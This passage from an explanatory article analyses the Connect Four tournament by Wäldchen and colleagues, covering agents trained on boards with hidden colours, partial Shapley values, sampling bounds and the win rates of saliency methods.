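A estimates how much better a move turned out than the value head had predicted, and r is the move's new probability divided by its probability when the agent played it. The update makes the move more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Clipping keeps each update small. For example, if the agent chose a move with positive A with probability 0.30, raising that probability above 0.36 does not improve the objective any further in that update. L_value penalises the value head for wrong predictions.

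H is the entropy of the seven probabilities, which is highest when all columns are equally likely. The term encourages the agent to keep trying different moves, but only weakly. H is at most ln 7, or about 1.95, so spreading the probabilities evenly lowers the loss by less than 0.02. This weakness contributes to the erratic behaviour of PI-100 when it sees very few colours.

These settings are nearly enough to rebuild the agent, but the list of training parameters doesn't include the total number of games, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to decide when to stop training.

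Training also gives a missing colour a meaning. If the value head minimises squared error, as is usual in PPO, its best prediction is the average result over all the full boards consistent with the masked one, weighted by how often they occur in self-play. This is essentially conditional removal, but the network learns the average from games, so nobody has to estimate the probabilities separately. The policy head must instead find a good move despite the uncertainty. In the position with five pieces, that means blocking the fourth column even though the threat may not be there.

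### The cost in playing strength

Training on masked boards makes an agent weaker when it sees the full board. Wäldchen and colleagues measured this by letting each agent play 1,000 games against tree search at three levels of difficulty, always choosing its most likely move. They also took a game between two copies of a perfect solver and counted how many of its 41 moves each agent considered most likely. Crespo's agent serves as a reference:

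| | Crespo | FI | PI-50 | PI-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, 500 simulations | 0.920 | 0.972 | 0.793 | 0.684 |
| Win rate, 1,000 simulations | 0.896 | 0.936 | 0.660 | 0.469 |
| Win rate, 2,000 simulations | 0.825 | 0.910 | 0.497 | 0.328 |
| Solver's moves matched, out of 41 | 38 | 39 | 39 | 29 |

FI beat Crespo's results at every level, so the new network and encoding do not explain the other two agents' weaker results. PI-50's win rate was 18 percentage points lower than FI's against the weakest opponent and 41 points lower against the strongest. Each win rate is based on 1,000 games, so chance in the games themselves accounts for only a point or two.

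Yet PI-50 matched as many of the solver's moves as FI did. The match count and the win rates disagree because the solver's game is a single line of nearly flawless play, whereas an opponent that makes mistakes leads the agent into many other kinds of positions. A move that differs from the solver's may also be just as good. The match count is enough to show that PI-100 is much weaker, but it is too crude to compare PI-50 with FI. The win rates are better evidence of what PI-50 lost.

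Part of the lost strength may come from lack of practice with full boards. With 20 pieces on the board, the mask rule shows PI-50 the whole board on one turn in ten and PI-100 on one turn in twenty. The same network also has to learn to play under uncertainty, and its opponent in self-play makes more mistakes because it can't see everything either. More training or a larger network might therefore recover some of that strength.

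The first player in Connect Four can always win with perfect play, but according to the position counts in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025), only one of the seven opening moves keeps that win. Two others lead to a draw, and the remaining four lose. This sensitivity to small errors is useful for testing saliency maps, because a masker that hides the wrong colour can make its team lose.

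### Does play get worse as colours disappear?

The tournament can compare saliency methods only if the agent plays better with more information. If PI-50 played equally well whatever it saw, every method would get the same score. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore hid a growing share of the colours at random and tracked how well each agent played against three opponents: the perfect solver, tree search with 1,000 simulations, and the same agent with a full view of the board. Their slides label the tree-search curve with 2,000 simulations, so it is unclear how strong that opponent was. As in the tournament, the agents sampled each move from the probabilities they assigned to the possible moves.

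A steady decline is not guaranteed. An ideal player facing a given opponent could ignore any extra information that didn't help, but a trained network might not. It may react to an irrelevant piece, or it may have had more practice with partly hidden boards than with complete ones. PI-100 is an obvious candidate for the second problem because complete boards are so rare in its training.

The agents never beat the solver, so Wäldchen and colleagues measured how many turns the agents lasted. This works because the solver, written by Pascal Pons, computes the exact distance to the end of the game as well as the outcome, so it can win as fast as possible or delay a loss as long as possible. A game between two solvers always lasts 41 turns, and an agent that moves at random loses after 12 on average.

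With every colour visible, FI lasted longest, but its games became much shorter as colours were hidden, until it was hardly better than random. PI-50's games were slightly shorter to begin with but shortened more gradually. Even with no colours visible, it lasted longer than the random agent, presumably because the column heights still give some information about which moves are sensible. As more colours were hidden, both agents also won fewer games against tree search and against copies of themselves that saw every colour, and their wins fell almost steadily in each case.

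The two curves roughly illustrate the problem with deletion tests. FI is an ordinary network that was never trained on pieces without a colour, so its play suffers from both the lost information and the unfamiliar input. PI-50 was trained on such boards, so its decline should mostly reflect lost information until about half the colours are hidden. Beyond that point, the boards are outside PI-50's training range too. The comparison is imperfect because the two agents differ in strength from the start, but FI's collapse would be a poor measure of how much the missing colours matter.

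PI-100 behaved differently against the solver. It was the weakest of the three with a full board, and its games became slightly longer as it saw fewer colours. Against the other two opponents, it got worse with fewer colours. The longer games against the solver don't prove that information harms PI-100, because losing slightly later is a less direct sign of good play than winning. But they make the agent a doubtful choice for a test that relies on better information leading to better play.

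The curves also average over random selections, so they show only that the number of visible colours matters. In a tournament between saliency methods, both teams see the same share of the board, so it must also matter which colours they see. Wäldchen and colleagues later examined this by drawing similar curves with colours chosen by the saliency methods.

The researchers chose PI-50 for the tournament as a compromise. FI is the strongest player but was not trained with hidden colours, while PI-100 was trained on almost every level of hiding but plays much worse. PI-50 is strong enough that none of the three researchers could beat it, and its play declines in the way the test requires. However, it is reliable only when at least about half of the colours are visible, which also restricts how Shapley values can be computed from it.

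All of these results may depend on the particular networks that training produced. Reinforcement learning with the same settings can produce agents of quite different strength, because each run starts from different random parameters and generates its own games. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs. The slides give standard deviations of about 0.01 to 0.03 for the tournament win rates, but these describe variation between games played with the same trained agent. A second PI-50 might rely on different pieces, and a saliency method that works well for the first might work less well for the second.

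## How are Shapley values computed from such an agent?

An agent trained on partly hidden boards gives a meaningful output for many different sets of visible colours, so its network can serve directly as a characteristic function. Number the pieces on the board from 1 to t, and write x(S) for the board on which only the colours in S are visible. The network has two outputs, and Wäldchen and colleagues define one function for each:

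$$\nu_{\text{pol}}(S)=P(a^*\mid x(S)),\qquad \nu_{\text{val}}(S)=V(x(S))$$

P is the probability from the policy head, V is the estimate from the value head, and a* is the column the agent gives the highest probability on the full board. Because a* stays fixed, ν_pol tracks the probability of that column as colours disappear. ν_pol lies between 0 and 1, and ν_val lies between −1 and 1.

To compute either function for a set S, the tester hides the colours outside S and runs the network once. Neither function needs filler values for the hidden colours, because the network learned to handle them during training.

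The scores measure the importance of each piece's colour, not of the whole piece. A piece of either colour can also matter by supporting the cell where the next piece will land. Occupied cells stay visible when colours are hidden, so ν(∅) already includes that effect and no piece gets credit for it.

### Explaining the move or the situation

Wäldchen and colleagues use ν_pol for their saliency maps because the policy head plays the games, while the value head only helps with training. Beechey and colleagues similarly use separate Shapley values to explain an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions.

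The two functions can give the same colour scores with different signs. Suppose the agent can win at once in either the third or the sixth column, and gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the colours of the line through the sixth column are hidden, the agent may play the third column almost every time. Revealing those colours then lowers the probability of the chosen move, the third column, so they tend to get negative scores under ν_pol. They would not under ν_val, because having a second way to win doesn't make the player's position worse.

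ν_pol also differs from conditional removal. In the position with five pieces, an ordinary network that blocks only real threats would have an average blocking probability somewhere between 0 and 1 over the possible boards. The player trained on hidden colours should block either way, so ν_pol is already close to 1 and revealing the two colours adds little. This is a sensible result for a map of the player's decision, since the player did not need those colours to find the move.

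### Revealing colours in random order

The exact Shapley value requires ν for every subset of the colours. With 40 pieces on the board, there are about 1.1 trillion subsets. Wäldchen and colleagues instead use the definition in terms of orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{t!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl(\nu(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-\nu(P_i^\pi)\bigr)$$

The sum runs over all t! orders π, and P_i^π is the set of colours that come before i in π. Permutation sampling estimates this average from a random sample of orders.

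A small example shows how it works. Pieces A, B and C form an opponent's threat, which the agent blocks, and piece D is irrelevant. To keep the numbers small, treat only these four colours as features and leave all others visible. Let ν be 0.9 when A, B and C are all visible, 0.5 when two of them are, and 0.2 otherwise. If a random order is D, B, A, C, the program records:

| Colour revealed | Value before | Value after | Change |
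|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

In other orders, A might come first and add nothing, or last and add 0.4. Averaged over all 24 orders, A, B and C each get 0.233 and D gets 0. The scores add up to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, as the efficiency axiom requires.

One order provides a change for every piece, so the program does not need a separate sample for each. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, point out that going through an order of t features takes t + 1 evaluations. This is about half as many as computing the "before" and "after" values separately, because each feature's "after" value is the next feature's "before" value.

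### How many orders are enough?

Wäldchen and colleagues want each score to be within ε = 0.01 of the true Shapley value with a probability of at least 99%, which means a failure probability δ of 0.01. They use

$$N=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}\approx 26{,}500$$

samples. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent random numbers can stray from its expected value. It is four times too low for this purpose.

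The general version appears in Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*:

$$N\ge\frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here r is the difference between the largest and smallest possible values of the numbers in the average, which are changes in ν_pol. A probability can rise from 0 to 1 or fall from 1 to 0, so the changes lie between −1 and 1, and r is 2. Wäldchen and colleagues' formula has r = 1, which would be correct if revealing a colour could never make the chosen move less likely, but the position with two winning columns shows that it can.

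With r = 2, the formula gives about 106,000 samples, a correction that is not in the paper but follows from arithmetic. The 26,500 samples guarantee an error of at most 0.02 with 99% probability, but for an error of at most 0.01, the same inequality allows a failure probability of up to 53%. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019), which Wäldchen and colleagues cite for a faster method, does include the factor of four.

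The guarantee applies to each piece separately, so on a board with 20 pieces the chance that at least one score is off could be as high as 20%. Jia and colleagues cover all features at once by dividing δ among them, which here raises the number of orders to about 166,000. Using ν_val would also raise the number of samples, to about 424,000 per piece, because its changes lie between −2 and 2.

The correction matters for the stated guarantee but probably not for the maps. Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which every change is at one of the two extremes. In the example with four pieces, the changes for A are 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with equal probability. Their standard deviation is 0.17, so after 26,500 orders the typical error of A's score is about 0.001. Maleki and colleagues warn against relying on such estimates for a strict guarantee, because the normal approximation behind them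 is exact only for infinitely many samples. But with tens of thousands of samples of a bounded quantity, the approximation is usually good.

### Partial Shapley values

On a board with 20 pieces, half of the Shapley value's weight falls on cases where fewer than ten colours are visible before the new one appears. PI-50's outputs are unreliable when so few colours are visible.

PI-100's wider training range would allow full Shapley values, but its play is weaker and more erratic. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore define partial Shapley values, which use only orders in which enough colours are visible before colour i appears:

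$$\phi_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{t!}\sum_{\pi:\ |P_i^\pi|\ge m}\bigl(\nu(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-\nu(P_i^\pi)\bigr)$$

For PI-50, m is half the number of pieces, rounded up. With 20 pieces, each change comes from revealing one more colour, after which between 11 and 20 colours are visible. These counts all get the same weight, just as they were equally likely in training.

The example shows what the restriction does. This table gives the average change when a colour appears, depending on how many of the other three are already visible:

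| Already visible | Average change for A | Average change for D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0 |

The full Shapley value of A is the sum of its column divided by four, or 0.233. With m = 2, only the last two rows count, and their sum divided by four is 0.183. B and C get the same score as A, so the total is 0.55 instead of 0.7.

The formula above, from the paper's appendix, divides by the number of all orders, but the main text describes sampling only from the allowed orders. A plain average over the allowed orders gives 0.367 for each of the three pieces, for a total of 1.1. The ranking is the same in both versions, because every piece has the same number of allowed orders, but the scores are on different scales and cannot be compared directly.

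### What survives of the axioms

Three of the four Shapley axioms still hold:

- Symmetry: if two colours are interchangeable, swapping them turns every allowed order for one into an allowed order for the other, with the same change in ν.
- Linearity: each score is still a sum of values of ν with fixed weights.
- Null player: a colour that never changes ν still gets zero, because every term in its sum is zero.

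Efficiency does not hold, as Wäldchen and colleagues prove with a function ν that equals 1 if at least m colours are visible and 0 otherwise. Every allowed change in ν is then zero, so all the scores are zero, even though ν rises from 0 to 1 when everything is shown instead of nothing.

A weaker form of efficiency remains, however. Within a single order, the allowed changes add up to the difference between the full board and the board with only the first m colours. Averaging over all orders gives

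$$\sum_i\phi_i^{(m)}=\nu(\{1,\dots,t\})-\overline{\nu}_m$$

where the last term is the average of ν over all sets of exactly m colours. In the example, three of the six possible pairs contain two pieces of the threat and have the value 0.5, and the other three have the value 0.2. Their average is 0.35, and 0.9 − 0.35 is 0.55, as before. The scores therefore still divide up a definite amount, namely what the full board adds to a random selection of m colours. For a test that reveals half the colours, this is arguably a better starting point than an empty board.

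Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, consider efficiency unnecessary in some applications and study semi-values, a wider family that need not satisfy it. To compute a semi-value, one repeatedly draws a number q between 0 and 1, reveals each of the other features with probability q, and records the change when feature i is added. The average of these changes is the Shapley value if q is drawn uniformly, and the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, if q is always one half.

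Partial Shapley values are similar but do not belong to this family, except when only the last position counts. Unless q is always 1, a semi-value gives some weight to boards with no other colour visible. A strict cut-off suits PI-50 better, since even a small weight on these boards would bring in unreliable outputs.

When the board contains the same evidence twice, the cut-off reduces the credit given to the redundant colours, and a stricter cut-off reduces it more. In the earlier example of a move that completes two lines, each of the six colours has a full Shapley value of 1/6, or about 0.167. If these six are the only features and at least three of the others must be visible, the partial value is 0.15, which is almost the same. But if all five others had to be visible, every score would be zero, because the other line would always be complete already.

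### A condition that fits only at one half

Anyone who wants to use another cut-off has to be careful with the paper's notation. The main text describes p as the hidden percentage but requires at least p·t colours to be visible before colour i appears. These agree only when p is 0.5. To hide at most a share p of the colours, the condition should be

$$|P_i^\pi|\ge(1-p)\,t$$

On a board with 20 pieces and p = 0.2, the printed condition allows up to 16 colours to be hidden, while the corrected one allows only four. At p = 1, the printed condition excludes every order, because a piece would have to come after all t pieces, including itself. Yet Wäldchen and colleagues treat p = 1 as the full Shapley value, so they probably meant the corrected version. The appendix defines p as the smallest visible share, which avoids the problem. The results for p = 0.5 are the same under either condition.

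### The cost of one map

For the full Shapley value, the boards with no colours and with all colours are the same in every order, so each new order takes t − 1 evaluations. The number of network evaluations for one map is then as follows, compared with the number needed to evaluate every subset exactly:

| Pieces on the board | 26,500 random orders | Every subset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 239,000 | 1,024 |
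| 18 | 451,000 | 262,000 |
| 20 | 504,000 | 1.05 million |
| 30 | 769,000 | 1.07 billion |

With up to 18 pieces, computing the exact value takes less computation than sampling this many orders. With 106,000 orders, exact computation takes less for up to 21 pieces. Sampling at this precision makes sense only in the second half of a long game.

Computing partial values takes about the same number of evaluations. Each order needs half as many evaluations but provides a change for only half of the pieces, so the program needs twice as many orders. If it drew a separate sample for each piece, a board with 20 pieces would take about 1.06 million evaluations.

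A gradient map requires one forward and one backward pass, which together take about as much computation as two or three evaluations. Half a million evaluations therefore take roughly 200,000 times as much computation as a gradient map. This is still manageable for a single position. One pass through the network takes about 165 million multiplications, so a graphics processor that performs ten trillion per second would need around eight seconds per map. But if a team makes 15 moves per game, computing its maps for a match of 1,000 games would take about a day and a half.

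Better sampling can reduce the number of evaluations needed. Wäldchen and colleagues mention two methods, kernel herding and group testing. Mitchell and colleagues use kernel herding to choose each new order so that it differs from the earlier ones. Under suitable conditions, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. Group testing, the method of Jia and colleagues, evaluates random subsets and uses each result for many features at once. It saves evaluations when there are many features, but halving the error still takes about four times as many evaluations. Wäldchen and colleagues credit both methods with a quadratic improvement in accuracy, which is right for kernel herding but not for group testing. They used neither, because a Connect Four board has few features and both methods add computation.

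A simpler improvement is to pair each order with its reverse. *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of this pairing, confirms that a single pair gives the exact Shapley values if features interact at most two at a time. A threat in Connect Four involves three pieces, so the result is only approximate. In the example, the order A, B, C, D and its reverse give 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, close to the true values of 0.233 for A, B and C and 0 for D.

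Accepting less precision would reduce the computation most. A masker only needs to rank the pieces to decide which half of the colours to show. In the example, 100 random orders would give A's score a typical error of 0.017, which is small enough to distinguish 0.233 from zero. On a board with 20 pieces, 100 orders take about 1,900 evaluations. Pieces with nearly equal scores might be ranked in the wrong order, but the map would take little enough computation to produce on every turn.

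## How do saliency methods play against each other, and which won?

PI-50 played for both teams in every match of the tournament, so the teams differed only in which colours their saliency methods revealed. DeepShap, Guided Backpropagation and the FW method, which searches for a small set of colours that preserves the agent's move, shared first place. Gradient maps, LRP and DeepTaylor formed a second group. SmoothGrad did much worse than these, but better than random scores.

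### One turn

On each turn, a team goes through five steps:

1. The masker runs PI-50 on the full board and notes its most likely move.
2. The saliency method explains that move by giving a score to each of the 126 entries in the three grids.
3. For each piece, the masker adds the absolute values of its scores in the red grid and the blue grid. It ignores the open grid and all empty cells.
4. The masker reveals the colours of the highest-scoring half of the pieces, rounded up.
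5. PI-50 receives this masked board and draws its move at random according to its new probabilities.

The other team then does the same with its own saliency method, starting again from the full board. With up to three pieces on the board, the masker hides at most one piece's colour, which a player could work out by counting. The choice of colours therefore matters little before the fifth move.

The absolute values in step 3 discard the difference between evidence for a move and evidence against it. Take the earlier position with five pieces, where Blue has to block three red pieces in the bottom row. Suppose a method returns these scores for the blocking move:

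| Piece | Red grid | Blue grid | Sum of absolute values | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, bottom of column 1 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Red, bottom of column 2 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Red, bottom of column 3 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Blue, top of column 1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Blue, top of column 2 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

The masker may reveal three colours. If it ranks pieces by absolute value, it reveals two red pieces and the blue piece in column 2, which counted against the block. The colour of the bottom piece in column 1 stays hidden, so the player cannot tell whether the threat is real. Ranking by plain sum would reveal all three red pieces and might win more games. But absolute values suit a test of influence, because a map of what influenced the decision should include strong evidence against the move, which the plain sum would rank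 last.

Adding the two grids also mixes different kinds of information. For a red piece, a gradient map's score in the red grid measures the effect of making the piece slightly more or less red. Its score in the blue grid measures the effect of making it slightly blue as well, which is impossible in a real game. LRP avoids this because its basic rule multiplies each score by the input value, so an entry of zero always gets a score of zero.

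### The FW method

The FW method adapts the search that Macdonald and colleagues ran on photographs. It looks for a mask m that leaves the probability of the chosen move a* as close as possible to its value on the full board x:

$$\min_m\ \bigl(P(a^*\mid x)-P(a^*\mid x[m])\bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le m_i\le 1,\quad \sum_i m_i\le k$$

This version needs no random noise because PI-50 accepts hidden colours directly, whereas the version for photographs had to average over noise in the missing pixels.

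Ideally, each mask entry would be either 0 (colour hidden) or 1 (colour visible). But there are 184,756 ways to choose ten colours out of 20, and about 138 billion ways to choose 20 out of 40. A yes-or-no choice also has no gradient to guide a search. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore allow any value between 0 and 1. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm computes how a small change in each entry would affect the objective, finds the k entries where an increase would help most, and moves the mask part of the way towards showing only those k colours. If fewer than k entries would help, it moves towards showing only those. It repeats this 50 times, and the final mask serves as the saliency map.

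The relaxation takes the search outside the inputs the agent was trained on. With k = 2, for example, the search may settle on four colours at a weight of 0.5 each. The network then receives four half-coloured pieces, although its training inputs contained only zeros and ones. Wäldchen and colleagues found that the agent almost always chose the right move on such boards, but sometimes changed its move when they rounded the mask to make each colour either fully visible or fully hidden.

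This problem resembles the bird's head that the same kind of search drew in a photograph. Here, though, half-coloured pieces don't help the FW method in the test, because the masker converts the mask into visible and hidden colours before the player moves, and they make the method's search less reliable.

Many mask entries end up at exactly 1, and the masker breaks such ties at random. This is a handicap when a test uses only the three most important pieces, but it hardly matters in the tournament. The slides by Wäldchen and colleagues limit the mask to a share of the pieces, rounded down. When that share is one half, the limit is never more than the number of colours the masker may reveal, so every colour with a weight of 1 is revealed and random tie-breaking can only affect the choice among lower weights.

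The FW method's objective is only to preserve the probability that the agent gives its preferred move on the full board. If that probability is 0.6, a mask that raises it to 0.9 counts as worse than one that keeps it at 0.6, even if the move wins. Wäldchen and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as optimising directly for winning the game, and conclude that DeepShap and Guided Backpropagation did very well to match it. The FW method is a strong competitor, but its result is not an upper limit on what a masker could achieve. It is still notable that DeepShap and Guided Backpropagation matched a 50-step search with only one or a few passes through the network.

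### The results of 36 matches

Nine entrants played one another in 36 pairings of 1,000 games each. A draw counted as half a win for both teams. DeepShap came from the SHAP software package and most of the others from the iNNvestigate package, all with recommended settings. Two entrants served as reference points. "Full" always revealed the whole board, and "Random" ranked the pieces at random. Partial Shapley values were not included.

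This table gives the win rates from the slides by Wäldchen and colleagues, with the methods in order of their average over all opponents. Each number is the share of games that the method in the row won against the method in the column. GB stands for Guided Backpropagation, Grad. for gradient maps, DT for DeepTaylor and SG for SmoothGrad:

| | Full | GB | FW | DeepShap | Grad. | DT | LRP | SG | Random |
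|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | – | 0.747 | 0.706 | 0.737 | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.834 | 0.887 | 0.935 |
| GB | 0.254 | – | 0.496 | 0.502 | 0.579 | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.765 | 0.861 |
| FW | 0.294 | 0.503 | – | 0.501 | 0.587 | 0.586 | 0.604 | 0.742 | 0.848 |
| DeepShap | 0.263 | 0.498 | 0.499 | – | 0.573 | 0.567 | 0.609 | 0.742 | 0.871 |
| Grad. | 0.217 | 0.421 | 0.413 | 0.427 | – | 0.502 | 0.512 | 0.686 | 0.819 |
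| DT | 0.226 | 0.384 | 0.414 | 0.433 | 0.497 | – | 0.528 | 0.681 | 0.805 |
| LRP | 0.167 | 0.385 | 0.397 | 0.392 | 0.487 | 0.472 | – | 0.677 | 0.810 |
| SG | 0.113 | 0.235 | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.314 | 0.319 | 0.323 | – | 0.676 |
| Random | 0.065 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.130 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.324 | – |

The choice of colours matters. DeepShap wins 87% of its games against Random, although both teams see half the colours. But even the best methods win less than 30% against a team that sees everything. Either the best half of the colours often lacks something the player needs, or none of these methods reliably finds that half. The tournament results can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody computed the best possible selection.

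### Which differences are larger than chance?

If a method wins a share w of n independent games, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

In an even match of 1,000 games, the standard error of a method's score is about 0.016, or slightly less with draws, so two equally good methods would usually score within 0.03 of one half. With 36 pairings, one or two larger deviations could easily occur by chance, so about 0.05 is a safer threshold for calling one method better.

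The results separate the methods into four levels: a top group of three, a second group of three, SmoothGrad, and Random. Matches within the top group ended between 0.496 and 0.503, and those within the second group ended no more than 0.028 from one half. Methods in the top group won between 57 and 62% of their games against methods in the second group. SmoothGrad lost to all six methods in these groups, and Random lost to SmoothGrad, by much larger margins. The order of the four levels is well supported for this agent.

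The slides list standard deviations without an explanation of how the researchers computed them, but most are close to the standard errors from the formula. The least certain difference between the top two groups is DeepShap's win rate of 0.567 against DeepTaylor, which is more than four standard errors above one half by the formula but only 2.4 standard deviations above it by the slides' figures. This casts little doubt on the grouping, because DeepTaylor also lost to the other two top methods.

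The methods in the top group are too close to rank. Against the full board, the FW method won 29.4% of its games and Guided Backpropagation won 25.4%. This difference is about twice its standard error, which would be weak evidence even if it were the only comparison. Averaged over all eight opponents, the order is reversed, with 0.586 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.583 for the FW method and 0.578 for DeepShap.

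LRP is probably a little weaker than gradient maps and DeepTaylor, the others in its group, although it did not clearly lose to either of them. Its average over all eight opponents is 0.473, about three standard errors below the averages for gradient maps (0.500) and DeepTaylor (0.496). Much of the gap comes from the matches against the full board, of which LRP won only 16.7%.

The first player can always win with perfect play, but Wäldchen and colleagues don't say how they decided which team moved first. An unfair split of first moves could have distorted individual results. The nearly even scores among the top three suggest that the teams alternated or drew lots.

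### Hiding less than half

The tournament always hides about half the colours, and a method's rank might depend on that choice. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore let PI-50 play against a copy of itself that saw the full board, and varied the share of colours hidden from PI-50 from zero to one half. The saliency method decided which colours stayed visible at each level. With a good method, the player's win rate should fall slowly as more colours are hidden, because the method first hides the colours the player needs least.

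This is essentially a deletion test that removes the lowest-ranked features first, with two improvements: the network was trained on inputs with missing features, and the score is a game result instead of a change in output. The test removes at most half of the features because PI-50 was trained with at most half of them hidden.

Wäldchen and colleagues say the curves confirm the tournament results, but the curves are not fully independent evidence. With nothing hidden, the agent plays against itself, so every method wins about half the time. With half the colours hidden, the set-up is the same as in the tournament matches against the full board, so the curves should end near the values in the first column of the table. Only the part in between can add evidence, mainly by ruling out that the ranking holds only at the one level of hiding the tournament used.

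### Moves into a full column

In his blog post *Our paper go accepted as long-form talk at ICML 2022*, Stephan Wäldchen wrote that hiding only colours makes it possible to train the player to always move legally. PI-50 came close but still made some illegal moves. The slides by Wäldchen and colleagues often give different illegal-move rates for the two teams in a match, so each rate presumably covers only one team.

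Guided Backpropagation and the FW method, two of the best methods, had the highest rates of choosing a full column. Both reached 6% against the full board, while SmoothGrad and Random never exceeded 1%. Longer games could explain part of this, because a team that loses quickly rarely sees a full column. But DeepShap played just as well as those two and never exceeded 2%. The colours that Guided Backpropagation and the FW method reveal may also make the player more likely to choose a full column.

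If an illegal move counted as a loss in the tournament, as it does in training, these two methods lost some games for a reason that has little to do with explanation, but the effect is small. In the match between Guided Backpropagation and DeepShap, the rates of illegal moves were 5% and 2%. If the two teams had split those games evenly, Guided Backpropagation's win rate would have risen from 0.502 to about 0.517, which is still a tie, and the groups would have stayed the same. A new tournament could avoid the problem by setting the probability of every full column to zero before the player draws its move. This would reveal nothing about the colours, because the open grid always shows which columns are full.

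### Why score by wins?

A simpler test would count how often the player repeats the move the agent chose on the full board. This would measure sufficiency directly and give a result every turn, so 1,000 games would yield many thousands of comparisons. It could also use the same positions for every method, whereas in the tournament each method faces the positions its own team's play leads to.

However, counting repeated moves treats all changes alike. In many positions several moves are equally good, so switching between them does no harm. In others, one wrong move loses the game. The win rate gives more weight to changes that affect the result. It also magnifies small differences between methods. If one method causes a decisive mistake on 2% of turns and another on 4%, the chance of at least one such mistake over 15 turns is 26% for the first and 46% for the second.

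The drawback of the tournament is that a player can win without a faithful map. If the agent chooses a bad move on the full board, a map that preserves its reasons leads the player to repeat the mistake. A map that happens to hide the misleading colours may lead the player to a better move and raise the method's win rate. The tournament results include only the win rate. It would help to also report how often the player repeats the agent's move, since a method that wins often but rarely repeats that move must be doing something other than explaining it.

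The random draw in step 5 gives the match variety and makes the score depend on the player's probabilities as well as its most likely move. If both players always took their most likely move, a match between gradient maps and LRP would contain at most two different games, one for each starting team, because neither method involves chance. But drawing moves at random also causes mistakes that no masker could have prevented. A player that gives the best move a probability of 0.6 will choose another move 40% of the time, even when it sees the full board. Starting each game from a different random opening and then playing the most likely moves would provide variety without these mistakes, though small shifts in probability would no longer affect the score.

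Saliency methods can either all play one another or each play a fixed opponent. With a fixed opponent, each new method needs only one match, and its result doesn't depend on which other methods take part. The team with the full board is a natural choice, but matches against it do not separate similar methods well. Guided Backpropagation and DeepTaylor won 25.4% and 22.6% against it, a difference of only about 1.5 standard errors. When they played each other, Guided Backpropagation won 61.6%, more than seven standard errors above one half. If Wäldchen and colleagues had published only the matches against the full board, the line between the top two groups would have been hard to see.

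### SmoothGrad and the meaning of zero

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad may have done badly because the noisy copies it averages over are not valid boards. The noise produces pieces that are 0.9 red and slightly blue, and empty cells that are partly occupied. Training included no such inputs, so the network's gradients on them don't necessarily reflect how it plays.

The tournament supports this explanation to some extent. A plain gradient map uses the same gradients without the noise, and it beat SmoothGrad in 68.6% of games, so averaging over noisy copies must have made SmoothGrad worse. But the invalid boards themselves may not be the cause, because the FW method also evaluates invalid boards and finished in the top group. The recommended noise level may instead be too strong for inputs made of zeros and ones. Averaging gradients over valid boards with some colours hidden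 at random could help separate these explanations. If that version did well, invalid boards would be the likely cause.

The way PI-50 encodes hidden colours may also favour some methods. It receives a hidden colour as a zero in both colour grids. Several saliency methods measure a feature's importance by comparing the input with a baseline, often zero. That choice is arbitrary for most networks, but for PI-50 zero means "colour unknown". A method with a zero baseline would therefore measure almost exactly what the tournament tests, namely what changes when the player cannot see a colour. It might score well for that reason and do worse on a network where zero has no such meaning. This is a conjecture that Wäldchen and colleagues did not test.

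Their results give it only mixed support. The FW method, which hides colours by setting them to zero, did well. But LRP, which also effectively uses a baseline of zero, finished in the second group, while Guided Backpropagation, which uses no baseline, finished in the first. The paper doesn't state DeepShap's baseline, and users of the SHAP package normally supply a sample of real inputs instead of zeros. Setting all three grids to zero would also be a strange baseline for this agent. A zero in the open grid means that a cell is occupied, so the all-zero input represents a full board of 42 pieces with no visible colours. The proper baseline would leave the open grid unchanged and set only the colour grids to zero.

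One could test the conjecture by training a second agent that marks hidden colours differently, for example with 0.5 in both colour grids, and repeating the tournament. If methods with a zero baseline fell in the ranking while the others did not, the earlier success of the zero-baseline methods would have depended on how hidden colours were encoded.

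## Do other tests of saliency maps agree with the tournament?

Other tests support the tournament's high ranking of DeepShap, but the results conflict for some other methods. FW, which also tied for first place, did poorly in a second Connect Four test. Guided Backpropagation did well in that test but failed a well-known check on image classifiers. Gradient maps and LRP, which finished in the middle of the tournament, did much better in the second test.

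### Finding the winning line

The second test by Wäldchen and colleagues uses positions where the rules of the game suggest the correct map. PI-50 finds a winning move in 99% of cases, and the obvious reason for such a move is the three pieces it joins to make a line of four. The researchers treat these three pieces as the ground truth. They let the agent play against itself and collected 500 positions in which it was at least 90% sure of a winning move. For each method, they counted how many of the three highest-ranked pieces were ground-truth pieces. If a move completed more than one line, the pieces in all of those lines counted as ground truth.

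With 20 pieces on the board and one line to find, a random ranking puts at least two correct pieces in the top three in

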